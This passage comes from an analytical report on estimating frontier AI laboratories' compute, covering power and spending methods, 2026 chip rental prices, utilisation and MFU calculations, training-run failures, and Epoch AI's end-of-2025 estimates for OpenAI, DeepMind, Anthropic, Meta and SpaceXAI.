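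The main weakness of the spending method is uncertainty about the price. SpaceX has agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. The chips are probably GB200s or similar, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. An analyst who knew only the payment and assumed $1.95 per H100e-hour would estimate that Google was renting 646,000 H100e, 2.3 times the likely figure, because Google is paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Prices had risen since 2024, and this contract is more expensive than most.

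### Anthropic: 75% of OpenAI by power, 42% by spending

Power and spending give different estimates of Anthropic's compute capacity relative to OpenAI's at the end of 2025. OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's.

Epoch AI bases its published estimate on the power figure. It assumes that about half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, at about 977. The average of 865 gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. The assumed Trainium2 share has little effect, since raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

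Epoch AI suggests four possible explanations for the mismatch with spending: Anthropic's growth came late in the year, its chips were cheaper, its chips did less computing per watt, or the power and spending figures use different accounting methods. The table can be used to test some of these. Its last two rows are based on the assumption that each company's spending grew at a steady rate through 2024 and 2025.

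| End of 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 74% |
| H100e estimated from power | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Cloud spending in 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |
| Yearly spending rate in December | $24.5 billion | $10.8 billion | 44% |
| Implied price per H100e-hour | $1.60 | $1.03 | 64% |

Less efficient chips explain little, because allowing for them only lowers Anthropic's share from 74% to 68%. Late growth in 2025 does not seem to explain much either. At the steady rate in the table, Anthropic would have spent about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports of about that amount. A late surge would probably have raised that figure.

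For the power estimate to be right, Anthropic must have paid about a third less than OpenAI for each H100e-hour. A discount is likely because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's, but the implied price of $1.03 is low even compared with the $1.30 to $1.60 that SemiAnalysis found for three-year rentals in August 2025. Anthropic's bill, unlike OpenAI's, also probably includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models. On a like-for-like basis, Anthropic's share would therefore be below 42%, which widens the gap with the power estimate.

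OpenAI's memo could also be wrong, since it is about a competitor. But a company seeking investors has more reason to understate a rival's capacity than to exaggerate it.

Evidence from individual sites supports a fairly high figure. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. A Mississippi site with another 200,000 H100e probably served Anthropic too. If Anthropic had paid OpenAI's rate of $1.60 an hour, its spending would have covered only about 770,000 H100e. The two sites would account for 670,000 of these, leaving 100,000 for all the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rented, which seems too few. A total of around 1 million H100e, at a price somewhat below OpenAI's, fits the evidence better than a total equal to either 42% or 75% of OpenAI's capacity.

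### When electricity is the limit

Power is useful for estimating capacity partly because it often limits capacity. A data centre can draw only as much electricity as its grid connection or its own generators supply. Suppose a site can draw 100 MW and has a PUE of 1.3. That leaves 77 MW for computing, enough to run 53,000 H100s. Any more H100s would have to stay in storage, or the others would have to run more slowly. If the owner replaced them all with GB200s, the site could run about 37,000 chips, equivalent to 93,000 H100e. Computing capacity would rise by 76% while the number of chips fell by 30%.

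Electricity is a small part of the cost. An H100 in this data centre uses about 1.9 kilowatts including cooling. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about 15 cents an hour, compared with a rent of more than $2. A laboratory could afford to pay several times as much for electricity if that got it power sooner, but it cannot easily buy a bigger grid connection for next month. Power therefore tends to limit the number of chips a laboratory can run long before electricity becomes a large item in the budget.

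Nobody publishes a good count of chips waiting for power. Air Street Press lists power, land, cooling and permits among the current constraints on new clusters. Of the roughly 2.07 million GB200s and similar chips in the projects it tracked in July 2026, operators had deployed about 100,000, were installing 309,000 and had only announced the remaining 1.66 million.

Those figures show how many more chips have been announced than are running, but they are a poor guide to the number in storage. An announced chip may not exist yet, and Air Street Press relies on public disclosures, which miss many private clusters. It also lists about 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 as still being installed, while Epoch AI estimates that a first batch of that size was online by October 2025. Counting those chips as deployed would double the deployed total.

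Chip sales are indirect evidence of whether power is short. Companies may buy chips they cannot yet power, to secure their place in the queue, but they will not do so for years. Epoch AI therefore argues that if Nvidia's sales keep growing, the industry probably did not have severe trouble installing chips in the recent past. The argument works only in hindsight, because a shortage that began last quarter might not affect sales for several more quarters.

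Local opposition can also limit the supply of sites. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) reports that a growing number of US Democrats have proposed restricting where companies may build data centres, halting construction, or both.

### Owning chips and signing contracts

A dollar buys more computing for a company that makes its own chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar arithmetic speed. Google also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI concludes that Google's cost is probably under $1.00 per H100e-hour. A billion dollars a year pays for 114,000 H100e at $1.00 per hour, compared with 71,000 at the $1.60 implied for OpenAI. Comparing budgets would therefore understate Google's computing capacity.

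Google also has no rental bill from which to estimate its computing capacity. The nearest item in the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet, is "Alphabet-level activities", which cost $16.8 billion in 2025. This was mostly AI research but included salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch AI calculates that if half of the total went on computing, DeepMind would have had more than 1 million H100e for research alone, a figure Epoch thinks may be too high. Because the 50% share is a guess, the calculation shows only that DeepMind's research capacity was probably large.

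A hardware purchase covers several years of use, so an analyst can't convert its cost to capacity as if it were a year's rent. SpaceX's AI business, then called xAI, invested about $6 billion in Colossus in 2024. At a rental price of $1.95 an hour, that would pay for 351,000 H100e for a year, but the site had at most 200,000 H100-class chips even after its second phase opened in early 2025. Spreading the cost over six years, as Epoch AI does, gives about $1 billion a year. The analyst then has to divide that by an owner's hourly cost, which is lower than the rental price.

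The price of rented chips depends heavily on the length of the contract. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what customers pay for a megawatt of AI capacity for a year. The last column converts these figures to prices per H100e-hour, assuming that every megawatt is IT power and runs GB200s.

| Commitment | Price per MW per year | Approximate price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months (CoreWeave) | $40 million | $3.80 |
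| 3 years (IREN) | over $20 million | over $1.90 |
| 5 years (several contracts) | $9.7–18.7 million | $0.90–1.80 |

Two laboratories with the same bill could thus differ fourfold in capacity if one rents by the quarter and the other has signed for five years. Owners charge more for short rentals because they may have to find another tenant before they have recovered their costs. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that building costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt per year when spread over five years, so the cheapest five-year contract barely covers it. The laboratory with the long contract pays less for computing but has to keep paying if its plans change.

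Much of the capacity in a signed contract may also not be running yet. Meta agreed in 2025 to pay the cloud company CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had revenue of about $2 billion, and its filing showed that only two customers each accounted for more than 10% of it. Epoch AI infers that these were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta was paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the full contract rate. An estimate based on the contract's full value would have counted capacity that CoreWeave had not yet delivered.

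### What rental prices showed in 2026

Rental prices are the most direct sign of how scarce compute is, because they show what buyers will pay for one more hour. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that prices per GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year and named purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. The Taiwanese article *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (TechNews, 2026) reports that the hourly price of a B200 reached $6.11 on 30 May, according to the price tracker Ornn, and had fallen back by late June. At 2.27 H100e per chip, the peak was $2.69 per H100e-hour.

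Different measures of the same market can give quite different prices. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, based on only 36 listings, was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The rental index is the better choice for an estimate based on spending. Using the advertised price would make a laboratory's capacity look 22% smaller than the index would.

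By late November, the market for long contracts had weakened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's finding that prices on some long leases had dropped 30 to 40% within a few weeks. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, gives the examples of SpaceX, which cut its rent for Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and GB200) from $15.50 to about $11 per chip-hour, and Anthropic, which returned chips. The lower rent is close to the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX, which works out to $11.46 per chip-hour.

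*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported on 30 November that GPU rents had risen over 2026, while the price AI companies charge customers for tokens had plunged. A developer that serves customers on rented chips was therefore paying more per hour and earning less per token. Such a developer may be limited by money even while chips are still available to rent.

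A fall in long-term prices alongside higher rents for the year suggests that customers expected computing to become less scarce, even though it was still expensive. Long-term prices may also have fallen partly because a chip on a five-year lease will have to compete with better ones before the lease ends.

In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported, citing brokers, that some developers were subletting servers they had rented for themselves. According to McKay, one of them was a well-known startup earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business, and a server broker expected AI firms to sublet chips when they are not training new models. Training needs come in bursts while a lease costs the same every month, so some spare capacity is normal for a company that trains only occasionally.

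Other companies were short of chips at almost the same time. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*, from November, reports that firms that lease and resell capacity were finding it harder to get enough for their customers. The shortage and the surplus can coexist because one company's spare servers may not suit another's work. The evidence is also thin. It consists mostly of brokers' accounts of unnamed startups and includes little about the largest laboratories. McKay cites Anthropic's rental of surplus SpaceX capacity as a sign that demand remained, but Parekh reports that Anthropic was returning chips.

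A developer that sublets a server values the rent more than its own use of the machine. At that price, more compute is probably not the best way for that company to get more research done. We can't conclude the same about a lab that keeps renting at $11 per chip-hour, though it may be renting the chips to serve customers rather than to do research.

Reletting also complicates the spending method. If a startup pays $100 million a year for servers and relets half of them, its bill covers twice the computing it uses. The new tenant also pays for the relet half, so adding up all developers' spending counts those chips twice. Developers may also be paying rents set before market prices changed. A laboratory that signed for several years at $2.00 an hour and pays $1 billion a year has about 57,000 H100e. If new leases fall to $1.30 and an analyst uses that price, the estimate rises to 88,000, even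 though the laboratory has the same number of chips.

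## From installed chips to useful work

Estimates based on sales can include chips that are not yet running, because a chip can take months to get from the factory to a working data centre. Because of this delay, Epoch AI counts only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 as running. Estimates based on power or rent avoid this problem because they start from chips that a laboratory can already use.

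A few months' delay matters this much only because sales were growing so fast. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so recent purchases made up much of the total. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and every chip takes L years to start work, then:

running stock = sold stock ÷ g^L

With g = 3, this gives 15.2 million for a delay of one quarter and 11.5 million for two, close to Epoch AI's figures. If growth slowed to 30% a year, a delay of one quarter would remove 6% of the stock instead of 24%.

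The delay has two main parts: assembling the chips into servers and installing the servers. Nvidia can book a sale when it delivers to a server maker, before the cloud company has received anything. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. New products can take much longer. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025, after the servers had arrived.

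Assuming the same delay for every chip can also mislead. In an example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost at once. If cumulative sales grew from 6.7 to 20 million H100e over the year, 11.1 million would be running at the end, counting all the older chips and a third of the 13.3 million new ones. Applying the typical one-year delay to every chip would give only 6.7 million.

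The correction for the delay between buying chips and running them belongs only in estimates that start from purchases. Epoch AI uses it to reduce Google's total from 5.0 million H100e owned to 3.4 million running, and Meta's from 2.3 million to 1.7 million. OpenAI's total comes from the power capacity of data centres it already uses, so subtracting a delay would remove the same chips twice.

### Availability, occupancy and utilisation

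The amount of work an installed chip does depends on its availability, occupancy and utilisation. Availability is the share of time the chip is in working order. Occupancy is the share of that time in which it has a job. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that the job achieves. A thousand chips have 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. With 95% availability, 684,000 of those hours remain, and 90% occupancy leaves 615,600. At 35% utilisation, the chips do the equivalent of about 215,000 chip-hours of work at peak speed, which is what 299 chips would do running at peak speed all month.

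Large jobs make it easy to count a loss twice. If one chip in a thousand-chip job breaks, the other 999 usually have to stop as well. Those chips still work and are assigned to a job, so their lost time belongs under utilisation, and only the broken chip's repair time belongs under availability. An analyst who counts the whole stoppage under availability, and then multiplies by a utilisation figure averaged over the whole run, subtracts the same lost time twice.

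*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi et al., 2025) describes how Google avoids double-counting lost time on its TPUs. Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip-time in which jobs have all the chips they need at the same moment. Runtime goodput is the share of that time which produces saved progress, so no lost hour is counted in both measures. Training jobs regularly save a copy of the half-trained model, called a checkpoint, and any work between the last checkpoint and a crash counts as lost. Program goodput is the time the calculation would take at peak speed divided by the time it took. In the paper's sample of Google's fleet, scheduling goodput was above 95% for jobs of every size, so most of the room for improvement was in the other two.

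### Working out utilisation for a real run

The standard measure of training speed is model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

MFU = (6 × parameters × training tokens) ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × chips × seconds)

Model FLOPs utilization is the arithmetic the model needs divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done at full speed. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Two run the model and four work out how to adjust the parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

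The start-up Reflection published all the figures needed for this calculation in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of the network, and the calculation should use the 23.4 billion parameters active for a given token rather than all 501 billion. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days, and gives each chip's 16-bit peak as 2,250 trillion FLOP/s.

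- Needed: 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Possible: 2,250 trillion × 6,144 × 1.89 million seconds ≈ 2.62 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- MFU ≈ 12.8%

Reflection reports higher figures, 21% at steady speed and 18% averaged over all the steps that ran. Both leave out the time when training had stopped. Reflection measures that separately as goodput, the share of the run spent on steps that the final model kept, which was 77.0%. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 13.9%, still a little above 12.8%. The likely reason is that Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days. Its report describes the 77% as including such events, but the numbers fit almost exactly if the 77% applies to the other 20.2 days:

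| | Share kept | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | | 21.9 |
| Cluster working on Beam | 92% | 20.2 |
| Steps kept in the final model | 77% | 15.6 |
| Average speed as a share of peak | 18% | 2.8 |

So in three weeks the cluster did 2.8 days' worth of full-speed work. That figure covers only the 64 chips in each 72-chip rack that Reflection assigned to the job. The other eight were spares that ran less important work. An outsider who counted all of the chips in the racks, about 6,900, would get an MFU of 11.4%.

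Splitting a model across chips accounts for part of the gap between steady speed and peak speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates a loss of roughly 10–15% from exchanging data with 64 GPUs. If the model's layers are also divided into four groups that work in sequence, chips waiting their turn can add another 15–25%.

The formula becomes less reliable after this stage of training. It leaves out the operations a model uses to compare tokens, which were only about 2% of the total in Beam's main run but grow with the length of the text. Reflection's reported MFU fell to 13.7% when it trained on passages of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at 512,000, and some of that fall is probably due to the uncounted operations. Reflection then used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. This took over twice as many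 chip-days as the main run. About 80% of those chips were generating attempts, which memory speed often limits, so a single percentage based on arithmetic would be a poor measure of how well Reflection used them.

### Failures in large runs

Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B, on up to 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, cites that figure. It also cites Meta's reliability study of two research clusters with about 24,000 older A100s, where failures became more frequent as the cluster grew. Lablup adds its own records from a cluster of 504 B200s in 2025.

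Dividing by the number of chips makes the runs roughly comparable:

| | Chips | Days | Stoppages | Chip-days per stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | 54 | 419 | 2,100 |
| Lablup's cluster | 504 B200 | 55 | 17 | 1,600 |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | 20.2 | 103 | 1,200 |

The three companies counted different things, which may partly explain why the newer chips look worse. Lablup's 17 events include machines that only slowed down, and Reflection counted recoveries, so one persistent fault could be counted several times. A failure rate is even harder to interpret without a chip count. *Mycroft* (2025) cites a Microsoft report of one failure every 45 minutes, which could be good or bad depending on the size of the cluster.

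At these rates, a job on 100,000 chips would stop every 17 to 30 minutes. Beam's restarts typically took about an hour. The median time to the first new training step was only 9.7 minutes, but the cluster then took another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of its normal speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before getting there. A job on 100,000 chips that restarted this way would hardly ever run at full speed. A company that wants to train at that scale has to make failures much rarer or let the job continue without the broken chip. Costello (2025), in *The Yield Rate of Large Training Clusters*, argues for the second option and blames NCCL, Nvidia's software for communication between chips, for letting one failed GPU bring down the others.

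Restarts account for only a small part of the time Beam lost. At the median of 9.7 minutes, 103 recoveries add up to about 17 hours, or 3% of the run, whereas Reflection lost 23%. The rest must have come from a few long outages and from repeating steps completed since the last checkpoint. Failures can also be slow to detect. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), NCCL by default waits ten minutes before treating a stuck operation as a failure, to avoid restarting a job that is only slow.

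Chips that slow down without failing may waste as much compute as chips that fail, because one slow server holds up the rest of a training job. Lablup cites research on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, where such slowdowns affected 59% of jobs using 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by about 35% on average. On Lablup's own cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job, often because it had become slow.

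### Why utilisation can fall while speed rises

Costello gives a typical MFU of 40% for training, but 20% for mixture-of-experts models that use 8-bit numbers, such as DeepSeek-V3 (2024). On an H100, whose 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, both percentages equal about 396 trillion FLOP/s. If a laboratory switched to 8-bit numbers and trained 50% faster, its MFU would fall from 40% to 30%.

Four-bit numbers make the effect stronger. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers roughly doubled the speed, from 18,800 to 37,200 tokens a second per chip. Hu reports 86.3% MFU for the 4-bit run, measured against the chip's 16-bit peak. Blackwell's 4-bit peak is four times as high, so measured against that peak the run's MFU was about 22%, compared with roughly 44% for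 the 16-bit run.

The 4-bit model was faster, but its error on its training data ended 2.1% higher than the 16-bit model's. Keeping the last four blocks of the network at 16 bits reduced the difference to 0.9%, but that version was only 1.4 times as fast as the 16-bit model.

Lower-precision numbers also help less when arithmetic is a small part of the job. In *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), switching text generation and model updates from 16 to 8 bits raised throughput by only 12%, though it doubled the chip's peak arithmetic rate. Generation took 24% less time and updates took 9% less, while a stage that stayed at 16 bits took as long as before. *LLMQ* (2025) reports a speedup of about 50% from 8-bit training on consumer GPUs, for models large enough that matrix multiplication takes most of the time.

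The same thing happens when a laboratory buys newer chips. Llama 3's 40% utilisation on an H100 was about 396 trillion FLOP/s, and Beam's steady 21% on a GB300 was about 473 trillion. Each GB300 did 19% more useful arithmetic at about half the utilisation. But the GB300's 16-bit peak is 2.3 times the H100's, so comparing peak speeds would greatly overstate Reflection's advantage per chip. Some of the shortfall is due to Beam's mixture-of-experts design, which has to send tokens between chips, something Llama 3 did not have to do. Software not yet tuned for the new chip may also account for some of it.

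### Engineering as a limit

Software for a new chip often arrives later than the chip. When Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on some of the first B300s, early test versions of PyTorch 2.10, the software most laboratories use for training, did not fully support the chip, and later versions ran more slowly. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the engineers had to search through the versions in between to find one that worked well. Reflection found that a standard routine gave wrong results for its model design on Blackwell chips, so it changed the design.

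These problems take up staff time as well as chip time, and engineers can measure both. Lablup lists the problems that occurred on its cluster while a team trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. When the job grew from 16 servers to 60, speed (presumably per chip) fell by 22%. A data-loading fault made the job take more than eight hours to start, wasting over 3,800 chip-hours per attempt on 480 chips. Correcting a mismatch between number formats made training 13.7% faster, and skipping some unnecessary padding gave another 14.5%. If those two gains multiply, their combined effect was equivalent to having about 30% more chips.

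Reflection restarted Beam for the last fifth of the training steps with improved fault detection and a different checkpoint schedule, among other changes. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, which added as much useful time as 1,600 more GB300s would have. The improved period lasted only 3.4 days, so fewer hardware faults may account for part of the gain. A separate gain is easier to credit to the engineers. They replaced a routine that had been interfering with communication, which cut the time per step by 10%, equivalent to adding about 680 chips.

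A systems team can also build automatic recovery. On Lablup's cluster, the median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when people did. 33% of automatic restarts succeeded, compared with 12.5% of manual ones. However, there were only 12 automatic cases, and people may have been dealing with the harder faults.

The time from an idea to a valid result is probably the best measure of engineering throughput, but laboratories rarely publish it. Suppose an experiment takes 30 hours of coding and debugging and 10 hours of computing. Doubling the number of chips would at best cut the total from 40 hours to 35, while tools that halved the coding and debugging time would cut it to 25. The laboratory could use the extra chips to run several experiments at once, but only if it had enough people to prepare them. Small trials do not always shorten debugging. Lablup's cluster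 had a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four, and engineers from several companies had to work together to find it.

Costello tries to measure the whole loss at once by estimating what share of a company's chip time goes into released models. He puts it at about 3% for Meta, 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic, and 10% for xAI. He guesses that broken machines, idleness, badly chosen runs and failed runs each take about a fifth of the time. This breakdown does not come from logs, and his company, Ceramic, sells AI infrastructure. A fifth for broken machines looks high next to the University of Chicago's 5%. The measure also counts most research as waste, although an experiment that rules out a bad idea is useful even if nobody releases the model.

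### How utilisation figures mislead

Nvidia engineers found that training jobs on a group of the company's internal clusters averaged an MFU of about 20% over two weeks, well below the 35–50% they considered healthy. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, report that only about a fifth of the workloads had software that calculated MFU. One job on 288 GPUs appeared to be among the best, with a calculated MFU of 54.3%, but counters on the chips showed 25.6%. The training software had used a formula that did not fit the model's design, so it counted operations the model never performed.

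A wrong parameter count can produce a similar error. If Reflection had used Beam's 501 billion total parameters, its MFU would have been 274%, which is impossible. In a model that uses half its parameters for each token, the same mistake would double the MFU, and the result could look impressive instead of wrong. Other inflated figures are accurate under their stated conditions. Beam did reach 21% at steady speed, and Hu's 4-bit run did reach 86.3% of the 16-bit peak. The "GPU utilisation" percentage in monitoring tools is an even looser measure. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that it can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip waiting for memory still counts as busy.

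Anyone comparing laboratories should therefore ask for the formula's inputs: active parameters, tokens in the steps that the final model kept, number format, chips reserved (including spares), and calendar time from start to finish. With these, they can recalculate MFU on the same basis for every run, as with Beam.

For a fleet with thousands of different jobs, Pedersen and colleagues propose a measure that needs no information about the models. It multiplies the share of clock cycles in which a chip's matrix units are working by the ratio of the chip's current clock speed to its maximum. If the units work in half of the cycles and the clock runs at 90% of its maximum, the result is 45%. In controlled tests, after a correction for padding, the measure came within 2 percentage points of the true MFU. Across 608 real jobs, it agreed less closely with the reported MFU, with a correlation of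 0.78, partly because some of the reported values were wrong.

The counters register every operation, including padding and results that a program recalculates to save memory. They also give the same reading for a 4-bit job and a 16-bit job that keep the matrix units equally busy, even if one trains the model twice as fast. A buyer who asks for the counter reading should also ask for tokens per second.

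## Comparing laboratories

Few laboratories publish enough about their training runs for outsiders to recalculate utilisation, so most comparisons instead use the number of operational chips available to each laboratory. Epoch AI (2026) publishes such estimates for the five American developers it believes have the most compute. A chip counts if the laboratory has access to it, even if it is sometimes idle. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so an analyst can start from their power or their bills. For a laboratory inside a larger company, the analyst has to start from the chips the parent owns and estimate the laboratory's share.

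### From Google's chips to DeepMind's

Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had the use of a little under a third of that:

4.98 million owned × 0.69 running × 0.46 for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Google divides its machine-learning compute about evenly between its cloud business and internal uses, and the 0.46 combines DeepMind's share of each half. The cloud half serves most businesses that pay for Gemini, DeepMind's main model, while the internal half includes DeepMind's research and the consumer version of Gemini. Epoch AI attributes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half to DeepMind, so the total is 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46.

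| Input | Central value | 90% interval | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owns | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million | Estimate from chip sales and analysts' reports |
| Share running | 0.69 | 0.55–0.88 | Assumed delay of half a quarter to two quarters |
| Cloud's share of compute | 50% | 45–55% | Statement by Google's finance chief |
| DeepMind's share of the cloud half | 35% | 20–61% | Guess |
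| DeepMind's share of the internal half | 57% | 40–81% | Guess |

Google disclosed only the third of these inputs, and it is unclear whether "half" refers to electricity, money or operations. Some evidence supports the two guesses. Each half of the running fleet is about 1.7 million H100e. Business use of Gemini probably took less than 1 million H100e of the cloud half, because Anthropic sells more AI to businesses than Google does and probably served all its customers with less than that.

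The evidence on the internal half conflicts. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of Google's total compute. That would be 1.37 million H100e, or 80% of the internal half, leaving only 20% for consumer Gemini, search, advertising, maps and everything else. This share looks too small, because Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, which uses a lot of compute to choose what people see.

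DeepMind's interval runs from 1.01 million to 2.55 million, a ratio of 2.5. If the factors vary independently, an exact chip count from Google would reduce that ratio only to about 2.4, while an exact figure for DeepMind's share would reduce it to about 1.8. Efforts to improve the estimate should therefore focus on finding evidence of how Google divides its TPUs.

### Meta's split

Meta uses its accelerators mainly for its frontier laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), and for the recommendation systems that choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. About 1.72 million of Meta's 2.31 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes 52% of the running chips, or 892,000 H100e, to MSL and adds about 91,000 for chips Meta may have been renting. Its final estimate of 996,000 is slightly higher than the sum because its model draws every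 input at random many times and takes the median of the results.

Meta does not publish the split, so the 52% is an estimate, with an interval of 33% to 81%. Two other estimates support a figure near the middle of that range. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to Meta Superintelligence Labs.

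Meta also said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending for the year would go to its "core business". MSL's share of AI spending could still exceed 50%, because the core business includes spending that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose that 70% of capital spending went to AI and the core business took 51% of the total. If the core business accounted for all the non-AI spending, recommendation systems would have received only 21 of the 70 percentage points spent on AI, or 30%.

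Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented. But Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) would have needed about 96% of Meta's running chips to match OpenAI, which would have left almost nothing for the recommendation systems that Meta's revenue depends on.

### The five laboratories at the end of 2025

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates in H100e. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are the ones derived earlier from power. The world shares assume that 16 million H100e were running, the figure for a one-quarter delay.

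| | Median | 90% interval | Share of world compute | Median a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 384,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 420,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 209,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 248,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 4% | 203,000 |

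SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus sites. Those sites held at least 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and the main uncertainty is whether part of another cluster was running by then. The table uses the figure from Epoch AI's model documentation, but the figure of 615,000 in the launch announcement also puts SpaceXAI fifth.

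A year earlier, DeepMind's median was above OpenAI's, and Meta's was above Anthropic's, but those estimates are weaker. DeepMind's interval for 2024 is wide, from 214,000 to 775,000, because Google did not say that year how much of its compute went to the cloud business.

Together the five had about 38% of the world's running compute. With a two-quarter delay, the world total falls to 12 million and their share rises to about 47%, allowing for fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips running. Epoch AI likewise concludes that the five probably had less than half. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and AI for biology and robotics, among other things.

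Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### What overlapping intervals permit

OpenAI's interval overlaps with both DeepMind's and Anthropic's, but the two overlaps support quite different conclusions. A rough calculation needs only the medians and the ends of the intervals. It assumes that the errors are independent and that each estimate is lognormal, meaning that the true value is as likely to be at least 1.5 times the median as at most the median divided by 1.5.

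A 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations, so on a logarithmic scale one standard deviation is:

s = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.29

This gives 0.170 for OpenAI and 0.282 for DeepMind. The gap between the two laboratories' estimates is ln(1.743 ÷ 1.583) = 0.096, with an uncertainty of √(0.170² + 0.282²) = 0.329. The gap is therefore only 0.29 standard deviations, and OpenAI has about a 60% chance of having had more compute than DeepMind.

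For OpenAI and Anthropic, the gap is 0.382 and its uncertainty is 0.275, which gives OpenAI about a 92% chance of being ahead. Their intervals overlap by almost half a million H100e, but Anthropic is ahead only if its true figure is high in its range while OpenAI's is low, or if one of the two figures is very far from its median. The same method gives DeepMind about a 79% chance of being ahead of Anthropic, and Anthropic about a 68% chance of being ahead of MSL.

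The 92% chance that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic is probably too low, because it treats the errors in the two estimates as independent. The Anthropic estimate uses the Nvidia chip mix from the OpenAI model and a power figure from an OpenAI memo, so some mistakes would move both estimates in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to 97%. Anthropic's low cloud bill and smaller fundraising also suggest that it had less compute, and Epoch AI calls it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind. The size of the gap is less clear. If the errors are treated as independent, the chance that OpenAI had at least 25% more compute than Anthropic is about 72%.

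### Research, final training and customers

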